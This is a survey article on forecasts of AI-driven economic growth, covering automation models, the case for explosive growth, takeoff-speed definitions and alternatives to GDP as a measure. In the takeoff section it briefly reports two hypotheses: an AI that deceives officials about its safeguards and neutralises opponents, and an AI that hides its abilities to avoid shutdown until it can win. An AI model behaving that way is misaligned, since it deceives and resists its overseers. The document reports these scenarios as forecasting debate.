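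Finally, they calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at the same rates as before. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. By 2023, capital would have earned almost none of the economy's income, instead of 42%, because machines would have been doing the same third of the tasks ever more cheaply.

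Growth depended on both automation and machines improving faster than people, so the 87% attributed to automation can't be added to the shares of other causes. If firms had automated the same tasks but the machines had improved no faster than people, nearly all of the growth would have disappeared as well.

The results for single industries are lower, partly because most of the industry data begin later. Stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced TFP growth up to 2017 by at least 20% in the computer industry, at least 50% in software and retail, and at least 57% in car making. For farming, where the data go back to 1950, the figure is 28%.

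The main finding holds when the elasticity, σ, changes. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, private business would still have lost at least 57% of its TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, it would have lost 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The estimates depend more on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between how fast machines and people improved shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves little reason to think that machines improved faster.

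Jones and Tonetti acknowledged this problem in Version 0.3, from January 2026, where they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That version had a gap of at least 5 points and attributed essentially all TFP growth to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The general claim that growth depended on machines taking over more and more kinds of work is easier to believe than any of these figures.

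### When machines can do everything

The model behaves very differently once no task needs people, a case Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the next phase of a long process of automation that runs from autopilots and computer-controlled engines to self-driving cars, so they could use past experience as a guide. They found that tasks which are hard to improve may limit growth, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

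It helps to see why both conditions matter. If machines do everything, output depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. Suppose, as Jones and Tonetti do in their simulations, that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, and that it takes $2.50 of capital to produce $1 of output a year. The capital stock then grows by

0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year

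If machines become twice as productive, each dollar of output needs only $1.25 of capital, and capital grows by 11% a year. Another doubling raises that growth rate to 27%. So if machines do all the work of producing goods but stop improving, growth is steady and might be quite slow. If they also do the research, they keep making themselves more productive, and the growth rate keeps rising, which leads to the explosion.

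None of this happens while some essential tasks still need people, because extra machines do not help with those tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95% of costs, while people do the other 5% forever. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold. After that, output can grow only as fast as people become more numerous or get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

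Research may also have weak links. Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2019 work, argued in 2025 that a few hard-to-improve steps could limit the benefit of automating the others. Economists disagree about how firm such limits are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this literature, describes a recent model of linked research fields in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough.

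### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated a future in which some output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel, and it works against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Jones and Tonetti set β at 3 in the formula that Bloom and colleagues used, so each doubling of the stock of ideas requires eight times the research effort to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

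In one run of the model, machines everywhere keep improving as they have in American private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

| | History continues | Everything behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
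| Growth in income per person, at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result by about 2060 | Income 13% above its old trend | Infinite income, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If past trends continue, growth will speed up so slightly that hardly anyone will notice. At 2.5% a year, income per person doubles in 28 years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

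Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last few tasks. In one variant, 3% of tasks stay with people forever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In another, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes. In the third, people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If history continues, growth looks the same in all three variants for about 75 years, so people living then could not use it to tell which variant they were in.

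No real economy can have an infinite income, so a formula that produces one must leave out something that would limit such fast growth. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources, which AI can't create, and the time it takes to change organisations and politics.

The simulation of the fast case begins in 2020, with income per person already growing by 4.2% a year, more than twice its usual rate. American growth has not settled near that pace since 2020, so "infinite income by 2060" is better read as infinite income about forty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

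Whether growth explodes depends largely on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the flywheel feeds back on itself. Below one, each round of progress brings a somewhat smaller one, and growth settles at a steady rate. Above one, growth keeps accelerating. They give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

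If historical trends continue, this is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or about one. In the computer case, it is about two. Their more exact figures are 0.95 and 2.06.

A value of 0.95 is very close to the threshold. It implies that growth in income per person would eventually settle at 19% a year, although the economy would take a very long time to get near that rate. The result also depends on the elasticity. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rough formula gives about 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if historical trends just continued. With σ at 0.2, it gives about 0.9. The model therefore gives good reason to expect a slow start, at least if automation continues at its historical pace, but it is a much weaker guide to where growth would end up.

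Jones's newest figures, in slides dated 1 May 2026, have growth rising to 3.0% instead of the earlier 2.9% if history continues, and to 13.0% instead of 9.6% in the fast case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, dates the 13% to 2040 and gives the elasticity behind it as 0.2. At 13% a year, income per person would double in less than six years, so Jones's fast case is slow only compared with what some others expect. The blogger expects at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks general-purpose robots will replace people at the remaining weak links around 2030.

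### Earlier tests and estimates

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for statistical signs of an approaching singularity, a point after which growth accelerates sharply, and concluded that it was not near. Buyers were not, on the whole, spending a growing share of their money on goods whose prices were falling fast, as they would if those goods easily replaced others. Productivity growth was not speeding up either. The share of income going to the owners of capital was growing, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was close.

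Newer figures from Jones and Tonetti are relevant to two of these tests. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which appears to support the singularity view. But the share going to computers fell over the same period, so most of the increase must have gone to owners of other assets. Weaker competition between firms could also raise capital's share without any automation.

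Tests like these are better at ruling out a rapid acceleration already under way than at predicting one. In the simulation where history continues, growth stays close to its old trend for decades even when it later explodes. Bayesian Investor also notes that the data series Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023. That is too early to show much about the effects of recent AI.

Other economists have forecast only the next ten years. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices in a reply the same year and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher than without AI on the first estimate and about 7% higher on the second.

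Both estimates are now out of date, because they were based on what AI could do in 2024 and on studies of even earlier systems. They differed because they relied on different judgements about how many tasks AI would affect and how much money it would save on each. Neither covered the case where machines could do nearly all human work.

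## The view that an automated economy could double in about a year

Carl Shulman and several other researchers start from the case those ten-year forecasts left out, in which machines can do every kind of work. They see no economic law that makes output take decades to double. Once machines could build every part of the economy, including the robots and computers that run it, growth would depend on how fast they could duplicate all of it.

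### A shortage of workers

On this account, output doubles slowly today because nobody can manufacture workers. Firms could build factories much faster, but the world's population grows by only about 1% a year, so the extra factories would soon lack workers and each would add less than the one before. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that when returns fall to around 2% a year, many people would rather spend their money than invest it. Most of what the economy produces therefore goes to consumption.

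Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates the shortage with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise output. A second billion would help less, and after ten billion, another billion would make almost no difference because nobody would be left to use them. If AI could use a laptop as well as a person can, users could be supplied along with the laptops, and the limit on output would be much higher.

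Davidson finds support for this in history. For thousands of years, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, and growth there stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. AI that could do research would restore this feedback loop, because new ideas would again lead to more workers, this time in the form of AI. But estimates of ancient output are very uncertain. Davidson also acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth again.

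### Growth theory with and without human labour

The Cobb–Douglas formula, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), makes the argument more precise. The table sets α to 0.3, keeps productivity fixed, and doubles the capital stock four times. In the middle column, the number of workers stays the same. In the last column, machines do the workers' jobs, and the number of these machines doubles along with the rest of the capital.

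| Capital stock | Output with a fixed number of workers | Output if machine workers double too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 8 |
| 16 | 2.30 | 16 |

With a fixed number of workers, wear and tear rises in proportion to capital but output rises more slowly, so eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out. With the figures from Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which people invest 20% of output, output would rise 22% and then stop growing. Investing 40% would raise the total gain to 65%, but growth would still end. Real economies keep growing because their populations rise and their technology improves.

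If machines supply the labour, output rises in proportion to the stock of machines, and Jones and Tonetti's figures give steady growth of 3% a year. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula Y = A × K. Investing more in such an economy raises its growth rate permanently, whereas in an economy that depends on human labour it brings only a one-time gain in output.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on this as part of a review of the arguments for and against growth of 30% a year. They assumed that technology stopped improving and that each AI worker was only as productive as the average American. Using figures for the United States economy in 2019, they found that growth would settle at

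growth rate ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost, in dollars, of the computing needed to replace one worker. They put c at about $15,000, on the assumption that AI could match a person with as much computation as a human brain does, which they took to be 10^15 calculations a second. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year and double in about 2.3 years. To double in one year, it would have to invest about 46%.

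The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu treated wear and tear as negligible, although their cost estimate assumes each chip lasts only three years. If 30% of the machines wore out every year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, even an economy that invested all its output would only just reach 30% growth at 2023 chip prices.

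The $15,000 figure also leaves out robot bodies. A spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, and adding one to every AI worker would cut growth to about 7% a year if 20% of output is invested. But machines can work day and night, and the price of a given amount of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. The calculation is good evidence that growth could be fast without any new inventions, but it supports a wide range of doubling times.

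Construction delays would also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu tested a version of the model in which new capital comes into use some time after investors pay for it. With an average delay of two years, an economy that would otherwise double in one year takes about 1.8 years. They consider this effect small beside the other uncertainties, which is fair when judging whether growth could reach 30%, but it is large when judging whether output could double in a year.

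If machines also did the research, growth would accelerate, as in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Doubling the number of machines and machine workers doubles output if technology stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from the data of Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. An economy that doubled its research along with everything else would therefore produce 2.5 times as much, and its next doubling would take less time. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all the machines and machine workers, without better technology, raised output by only a little over 60%, perhaps because land or some raw material was scarce.

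Research effort could also grow much faster than it does now. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human mental work. The second figure comes from trends in computing and software, so it describes growth in available AI work rather than in discoveries. Fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

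### Partial automation

The research institute Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), to study the period before automation is complete. Users can run it online with their own assumptions. In *GATE*, spending on chips and AI research lets AI do a growing share of tasks, while the tasks that people still do limit output, much as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Investment gradually becomes able to expand the supply of labour, and the economy moves towards AK growth.

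*GATE* also has a penalty for building quickly. Adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs

I + a × I² / (2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra costs. If a were five years, building fast enough to double the stock in one year would raise the cost of each dollar's worth of new capital to about $2.70.

Epoch AI says that simplifications in *GATE* could make its forecasts too low or too high. The model leaves out AI's effect on technologies other than AI software and hardware, partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit. This could make the forecasts too low. They could also be too high, because the model does not separate manual from mental tasks, even though AI has progressed more slowly in physical work. The model also assumes that a single benevolent planner chooses all investment,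 while real companies might invest less in research because competitors share the benefits.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is possible for a while even if people still do some of the work. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-third, close to Jones and Tonetti's preferred value. Output would then rise 32-fold. If that took ten years, growth would average 41% a year.

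Most of that gain comes from moving everyone to the remaining tasks, which gives each task ten times as many equally able people. Jones and Tonetti leave out this move, and without it output would rise only about threefold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument shakier than their others.

### How soon machines could pay for themselves

None of these models shows how quickly real machines can produce more machines. Shulman approaches this question through payback time, which is how long a machine takes to produce value equal to its cost. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. If it could do the work of a skilled person who earns $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work.

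Shulman adjusts this figure for the cost of expanding quickly. Chip makers normally spread the cost of a plant over many years of production, but an industry that doubled every year would have to pay for new plants much sooner. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To raise another $100 billion from that year's customers, it would have had to charge them about 2.4 times as much. Even if the full price of an H100 rose that much, the chip would still pay for itself in about a month.

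The figure of $100 an hour is harder to defend. Skilled people can charge that much because they are scarce, and billions of AI workers would not be. A chip also can't make another chip, and its earnings can only buy one from a plant that needs electricity, chemicals and very specialised machines. A payback time of a few weeks is a good reason to expect investors to rush to buy chips, but it does not show that the economy could double that quickly.

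Shulman makes similar estimates for robots and energy. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software one could replace several factory workers. He expects robots to pay for themselves in well under a year as the technology improves. The best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in less than a year, and in about eight months in very sunny places. That payback time spreads the energy used to build the factory over years of production, so it would be longer during rapid expansion.

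He nevertheless thinks energy production could eventually double every month, if solar technology improves by roughly another factor of ten. He argues that this is physically possible because duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a couple of days using only sunlight. But duckweed does not have to make computer chips or steel, so its growth rate is weak evidence of how soon an industrial economy could grow that fast.

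### Three stages of automation

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how the physical economy might reach that point. They expect AI to master mental work before physical work, and they divide what follows into three stages. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the standard of the best, three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

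These factors multiply to 12, but they probably overlap, since the top firms may do well partly because they employ better workers. Doubling the number of manual workers would also raise output by only about 60% if α is 0.3, unless the number of machines doubled too. A factor of ten therefore looks generous, although AI might also direct people better than any manager does today.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can then build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think the number could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, even with today's physical technology. The third stage would bring nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of atoms. They suggest the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, based on a comparison with fruit flies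 and rats.

They estimate the one-year figure in two ways. The first compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to add about $2.6 trillion of value. Dividing capital by yearly value added gives 2.1 years, the time needed to produce a second set of factories if the new ones stood idle until the set was complete. (The note prints billions instead of trillions and inverts the formula.) If every new machine started work at once and all output went into more machines, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in about 1.4 years.

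Davidson and Hadshar then argue that AI could use the same equipment two to four times as productively, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less. They acknowledge that complex factories often take more than a year to build. Their estimate counts only the capital that manufacturers own, but manufacturers also depend on mines, power plants and railways, which would have to expand just as fast.

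Erdil and Besiroglu put the whole American economy's capital at about $70 trillion and its yearly output at about $20 trillion. These figures imply that the economy would double in 2.4 years if people reinvested all output and nothing wore out. But much of that capital is housing, which robots do not need. The right figure for industry and its suppliers may well lie between the two. Damon Binder, who helped suggest the method, has since tried to calculate that figure from input-output tables.

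The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, making its work worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months.

That price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes the robot, because factories normally last for years. If a factory normally recovers its cost over ten years, an industry that doubles in two years has to count that cost at five times the usual rate. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a two-year doubling would still be affordable because a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months.

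The correct figure is 4.8 times, but the mistake hardly matters. The payback time would be about 1.3 years if factories accounted for a third of a robot's price, and just over two years if they accounted for all of it. Davidson and Hadshar get about one year by assuming that AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Like Shulman's calculation for chips, this one relies on today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight than the comparison based on factories.

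The note's estimates for the first doubling are not entirely consistent. The main text gives around a year, while the appendix concludes that it would probably take a few years. The appendix also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw workers and materials from a much larger economy, as Hanson noted of fast-growing sectors in general, so they are weak evidence that the whole economy could double that fast.

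Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Forethought estimates that the growth rate of the robot population would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots took a year, nine doublings would take a little over five years and produce about 500 times as many robots.

### What a one-year doubling requires

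A doubling time of about a year also depends on how much output people reinvest. American manufacturing capital is worth 2.1 years of output. The next table starts from that figure and leaves out wear and tear and construction delays.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time at today's productivity | If AI doubles productivity | If AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
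| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 7.2 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |

If people saved 20% of output, as Western countries typically have, even a fourfold gain in productivity would not be enough to double the economy in about a year. Shulman expects people to save much more if investments return 100% a year, and says that those who do will soon have far more to reinvest. This is plausible, but nobody has seen how people behave when returns are that high. Many might prefer to spend much of their new wealth.

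Governments would also have to allow the construction. Shulman concedes that rich countries often restrict new homes, factories and power plants, but he expects some places to welcome them, such as the United Arab Emirates, which could gain enormously by permitting projects that the United States restricted. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation would prevent explosive growth at between 10% and 33%. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, yet other countries still industrialised. But England imposed those bans to keep its industry to itself rather than to slow it down. They also discuss nuclear power, which shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for a long time.

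Another shortage could replace the shortage of workers as the limit on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth became about 30 times faster after the farming era before population growth began to limit it. From this, a statistical rule for rare events gives a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster again. That figure rests on a single past case, and they lowered it after looking at likely bottlenecks. For example, people have built on only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land and use about a thousandth as much energy as the planet receives from the sun. Those limits leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold, but at one doubling a year that would take less than seven years.

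The most important assumption is full automation. Shulman says that economists who reject explosive growth often assume that AI will fail at some job people can do, such as management or marketing. He is right that this changes the question, but much of his disagreement with Jones is about whether AI will succeed at all of those jobs.

Even people who take explosive growth seriously have been far from certain that it will happen. In 2024 Shulman thought that a transition broadly like the one he describes was more likely than not to begin within 20 years. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu judged that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI that could match people arrived in time. In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 25%. He gave a probability of about 40% to growth slowing until output doubled only every 50 years or so. These estimates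 predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

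## The view that output statistics are the wrong measure

Economists like Jones and researchers like Shulman disagree about how fast AI will make output grow, but both mainly try to predict that growth. Others think output growth is a poor guide to what matters. They think AI could change who holds power, or what people can make, years before GDP growth speeds up, and perhaps without it ever speeding up much.

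### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether a takeoff is slow, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output would therefore grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years before it grew by 100% in one.

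Christiano expected a slow takeoff, though he put the chance of a fast one at about a third. He argued that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one, which would already be worth a great deal. He considered output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. If he is right, people will get some warning, and governments will have time to test weaker systems and prepare for stronger ones.

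A comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supports this view with arithmetic. Suppose AI can fully replace people, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from equalling people's to three times as much (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3). Four years before the start of that year, AI was producing only about 1% as much as people. Total output more than doubled over those four years, assuming ordinary growth in what people produce.

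The result depends on how fast AI's output grows. If it rose tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people (total output would go from 1.125 to 2.25, counting people's output as 1). Total output would have grown by only about 27% over the previous four years, assuming people's output grew by 3% a year. So Christiano's order holds if progress is fairly gradual, but the arithmetic can't establish that it will be.

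### Kokotajlo's case against using output

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, objected both to this definition and to using output to predict when powerful AI will arrive in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). One argument he rejected was that powerful AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth.

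Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters most. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. He compares using output to put a date on AI's arrival with extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

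He gives several reasons why power might shift first. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than people to take over millions of ordinary jobs, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Taking power can also be faster than changing an industry. Companies need years to design products and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Some routes to power, such as breaking into computers, need no new factories.

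An AI with harmful goals might not have to conquer anything if it could convince officials that its safeguards work and that the people asking for more are paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, so it would never raise output by much.

In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains an AI that is roughly as capable as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, so it hardly changes the economy. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which Christiano would call a slow takeoff, but by then the AI has already neutralised its opponents. In another scenario, profitable early AI gives people years of warning, but robots and self-driving cars reach the market so late that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%.

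These scenarios show that power could shift without a matching change in output, but they don't show how likely that is. Kokotajlo says that his arguments are not conclusive and that faster growth might come first. One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to seize power, so growth should speed up somewhat before the danger arrives. He replies that growth might not speed up noticeably until machines had taken over something like 30% of human tasks, an illustrative figure, and that by then they could probably also cause a point of no return.

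Kokotajlo also argues that by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed the claim about output with population figures, a fair stand-in for output in that period. World population grew by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. In Britain, population growth rose from 0.14% to 0.39%. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output because growth would speed up there first.

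For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo checked whether past growth followed Christiano's pattern. He looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found only two such exceptions, both before 3000 BC. The pattern has therefore held well, but estimates of such early output are very rough, and one exception coincided with the start of farming, which is one of the few changes on the scale that people expect from AI.

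### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated Christiano online in 2021. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly ended the world.

Part of his case was that governments and institutions limit growth more than technology does. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and approval took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. Unlike self-driving cars, which need permission to use the roads, a dangerous AI would not wait for permission. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also describes his argument that an AI expecting people to shut it down might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win, in which case output would show little sign of what it could do.

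Yudkowsky also doubted that progress would be gradual. He argued that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find any easy improvement early. He conceded that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people at first refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and later began to.

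The argument about regulation is the easiest to accept because it does not require a sudden leap in AI. It applies best to medicine, housing and transport, and less well to software, which companies can usually sell without regulatory approval. Software development has changed quickly, and Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. World output is still growing by about 3% a year. Yudkowsky expected this, but Christiano would also expect it at an early stage of a slow takeoff.

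### Why the same change can look large or small

Even if power and output rose together, GDP might be a misleading measure of what the economy could make, because it weights goods by what people spend on them. Economists call the choice of weights the index-number problem.

Suppose one sector doubles its output every year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow, and people spend half their money on each. Measured at start-of-year prices, total output rises by 50%. But with twice as much to sell, the fast sector will probably have to cut its price. If the price halves, the sector still takes half of all spending, and total output measured at end-of-year prices rises by only 33%. Neither set of prices is more correct, so statisticians often use a figure in between, which here is 41%.

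If the fast sector always takes the same share of spending, s, total output is multiplied by approximately 2^s each year. The table shows how this growth depends on s.

| Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of total output per year | Doubling time of total output | Total output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 2 years | 32 times as large |
| 20% | 15% | 5 years | 4 times as large |
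| 5% | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 times as large |

In every row, the fast sector produces about a thousand times as much after ten years as it did at the start. The world economy would grow faster than ever before if that sector received half of all spending, but only at an ordinary pace if it received 5%. Computing has been much closer to the bottom row.

The economist Philip Trammell thinks the problem is more fundamental. His paper *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) describes an economy that makes only food, and 5% more of it every year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too. But as they become well fed, they spend more and more of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, people would have the same amount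 of food as if nobody had ever invented them, but measured output would be lower.

This could not happen if everyone, rich or poor, divided their budget among goods in the same way, but the rich spend a much smaller share on food. Measuring output at one year's prices forever doesn't solve the problem either. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the old prices would rise enormously, but hardly anyone would be better off.

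Trammell believes that machines will probably be able to do all work one day and that prosperity could then explode. He is much less sure about GDP, because robots might invent so many new goods that people keep moving their spending to whatever is still scarce. His middle forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate, but he says it could be vastly higher, or even lower than today. He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold growth below that level.

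### Counting physical output

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoids GDP for similar reasons. Using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He does not convert this into GDP because the conversion needs prices, and prices would change completely once machines made everything, including more machines. He also thinks physical output is a better guide than GDP to military power, jobs and material abundance, which depend on how much gets built.

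Physical output needs weights too, because you can't add tonnes of steel to kilowatt-hours. Binder's tables record most things in dollars at 2017 prices. The choice of weights hardly matters at the maximum growth rate, because every industry in his automated economy then grows at the same pace and any weights give the same doubling time. It matters much more during the build-out, when the number of robots would rise from almost nothing while electricity generation grew far more slowly.

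GDP is still useful because it covers the whole economy, is comparatively easy to measure, and gives a rough idea of what a society can buy and build. Trammell accepts that in any given year, countries with higher GDP are nearly always more prosperous, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over decades. He objects to using GDP to compare possible futures. A product's small share of spending is also informative, because it means that buyers place little value on having even more of it. But what buyers would pay for a thousand times as many drones is a poor measure of what an army could do with them.

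### What to track instead

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, a set of twelve indicators for the United States that builds on Nordhaus's tests. In June 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
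| Mild | Computers and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, output per hour and total energy use; real interest rates; two measures of how much spending ends up with owners of capital |

For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how much it would normally vary if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% as mild. Chance alone should therefore put two or three of the twelve indicators in these groups. The continuation of an old trend can also count as strong evidence, and by the lab's description this happened with both of the strong indicators.

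The two measures most relevant to automated industry are those of where spending ends up. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines could make more machines with no human labour. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling.

Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. The tracker still rates productivity as neutral. Most of its data begin in 1997, so they include the fast growth around 2000, and one good year does not stand out much. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) also found only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and jobs, although financial markets had reacted strongly to AI news.

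The tracker would not satisfy Kokotajlo, because the lab chose direct measures of economic effects over early warning signs. He would rather know whether smaller AI failures come before disastrous ones, how many groups have advanced AI, and how worried people are about it. These are closer to what he cares about but hard to quantify.

Counts of robots are easier to collect and would show whether automated industry was growing. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, so a doubling in one or two would be a clear change. Total calculations per second are a better measure than the number of chips, because one new chip can do the work of many old ones. Energy use is also a helpful measure because factories and data centres both need a lot of energy, although more efficient machines could hide some of the growth. Other physical measures could mislead. Christiano told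 Yudkowsky that steel production might stay flat or fall before a takeoff, as manufacturers switched to making computers.

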